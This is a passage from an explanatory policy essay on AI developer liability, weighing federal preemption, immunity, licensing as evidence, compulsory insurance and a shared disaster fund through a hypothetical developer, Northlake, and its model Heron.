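Whether to preempt state regulation is a separate question from whether to grant immunity. If Congress overrides a state law that requires audits, Northlake no longer has to hire the auditor, but the hospitals can still sue over the attack. Congress could instead give Northlake immunity and leave the state law alone, which would keep the hospitals from recovering their losses from Northlake but still require it to hire the auditor.

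Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a draft bill that would override state AI rules while making lawsuits easier to bring. Developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty.

A federal law that preempts state regulation can also block lawsuits if it is carelessly worded, because courts sometimes treat a damages award as a form of regulation. An analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website raised this objection to a provision that would have stopped states from regulating automated systems, warning that victims would have no recourse against developers, even after catastrophic injury or death. But courts don't always read such provisions so broadly. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a case about a boat propeller, the Supreme Court held that a ban on certain state laws and regulations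 did not bar injury lawsuits.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from using any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" to impose new substantive duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. The U.S. House text preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. The hospitals could therefore probably sue over the design of Heron's filter, which falls outside all three areas. Northlake would have a better argument against a claim that it should have told the public about the flaw, because that claim concerns disclosure.

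The bill could remove much of this doubt by expressly preserving lawsuits, as the aviation statute does. Anthropic's framework recommends such a rule and would have courts resolve ambiguity in favor of the states.

thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* criticized the preemption in Anthropic's draft bill as stronger than the FRONTIER Act's. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic conceded the wording was "not precise enough". Cimino said the revision would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Those are regulatory powers, so the revision could satisfy state officials without changing anything for people who want to sue a developer.

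### How much protection to give

The case for legal protection is strongest when a review is voluntary. A California developer that ignores SB 813 breaks no law, but an advantage in court may persuade it to hire an auditor. The case is much weaker for a compulsory license, which the developer needs anyway to sell its model.

Protection would also make costs more predictable. Without it, a company could do everything the agency required and still face a ruinous verdict, and juries in two states could reach opposite conclusions about the same filter. Smaller developers would be least able to bear this risk. Juries also hear mainly from the people a product harmed. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court noted that patients who benefited from a device are not represented in court. Hospitals that had used Heron to strengthen their defenses would also be unrepresented.

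Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* takes an intermediate position. It argues that Congress doesn't need to pass new laws to hold AI developers accountable, because common-law liability already covers them and they lack the shield that Section 230 gives to internet services. It predicts that existing law will work well for at least a few years, but says that a healthy AI industry may eventually need profound changes to it.

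The main reason to keep liability is that a developer usually knows more than its regulator. Northlake knew about the flaw and the agency didn't, just as Boeing knew about the alarming simulator result for the 737 MAX. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company reason to act on such knowledge before an official asks. A lawsuit can also force the company to hand over internal documents, and the agency may learn from them what it missed.

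Lawsuits are slow, as Gary Marcus warned the Senate in 2023, and victims may never discover which model an attacker used, especially if it ran on the attacker's own computer. These are reasons to have a regulator as well as lawsuits, but they don't justify giving the developer immunity.

Fuller protection might be reasonable under conditions like those in *Riegel*, where the device manufacturer was protected after a long review and couldn't change the approved design without the FDA's permission. An AI agency wouldn't yet have reliable tests for the worst dangers, so a full defense would protect developers on the basis of a review that can't establish whether a model is safe. It would also make a lenient evaluator even more valuable to them.

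Treating the license as evidence is therefore the best of the three rules for now. A jury could give the license considerable weight if the agency had tested the safeguard that failed, and very little if nobody had examined the danger. Congress could borrow the exception in the 1994 aviation law and deny any benefit from the license to a developer that knowingly withheld required information. If tests improve, Congress could offer stronger protection for dangers that the agency has thoroughly examined.

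### Losses too large to pay

Neither lawsuits nor a license can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose Northlake is worth $20 billion and Heron contributes to a disaster that costs $200 billion. Even if the victims win every case, they recover about a tenth of their losses, and Northlake goes bankrupt.

Northlake also has too little reason to prevent such a disaster. A safeguard that lowers its probability by one percentage point prevents

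0.01 × $200 billion = $2 billion

of expected harm. But Northlake can't lose more than its own value, so the safeguard saves the company only 0.01 × $20 billion, or $200 million. If the safeguard costs $500 million, Northlake would lose money by adopting it, although society would gain four times the cost. An agency can correct this by requiring the safeguard, which is one of the strongest reasons to have advance approval as well as liability.

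Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters. Federal law requires airlines to carry liability insurance, and an AI agency could require proof of insurance before granting a license. Insurers that charged careful developers less would give them another reason to take precautions. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base their prices, so they might refuse to cover the largest risks or charge every developer nearly the same.

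A shared fund like the nuclear industry's could pay for more. The reactor operators' contributions come to about $15.8 billion. If eight AI developers had to raise that amount, each would owe almost $2 billion after a disaster that another company had caused. They would have a financial reason to watch one another's safety practices and to support strict rules. The fund would still cover only about 8 percent of a $200 billion loss. If Congress capped the developers' liability, taxpayers or the victims would bear the rest, and Congress would have to decide in advance which of them should.
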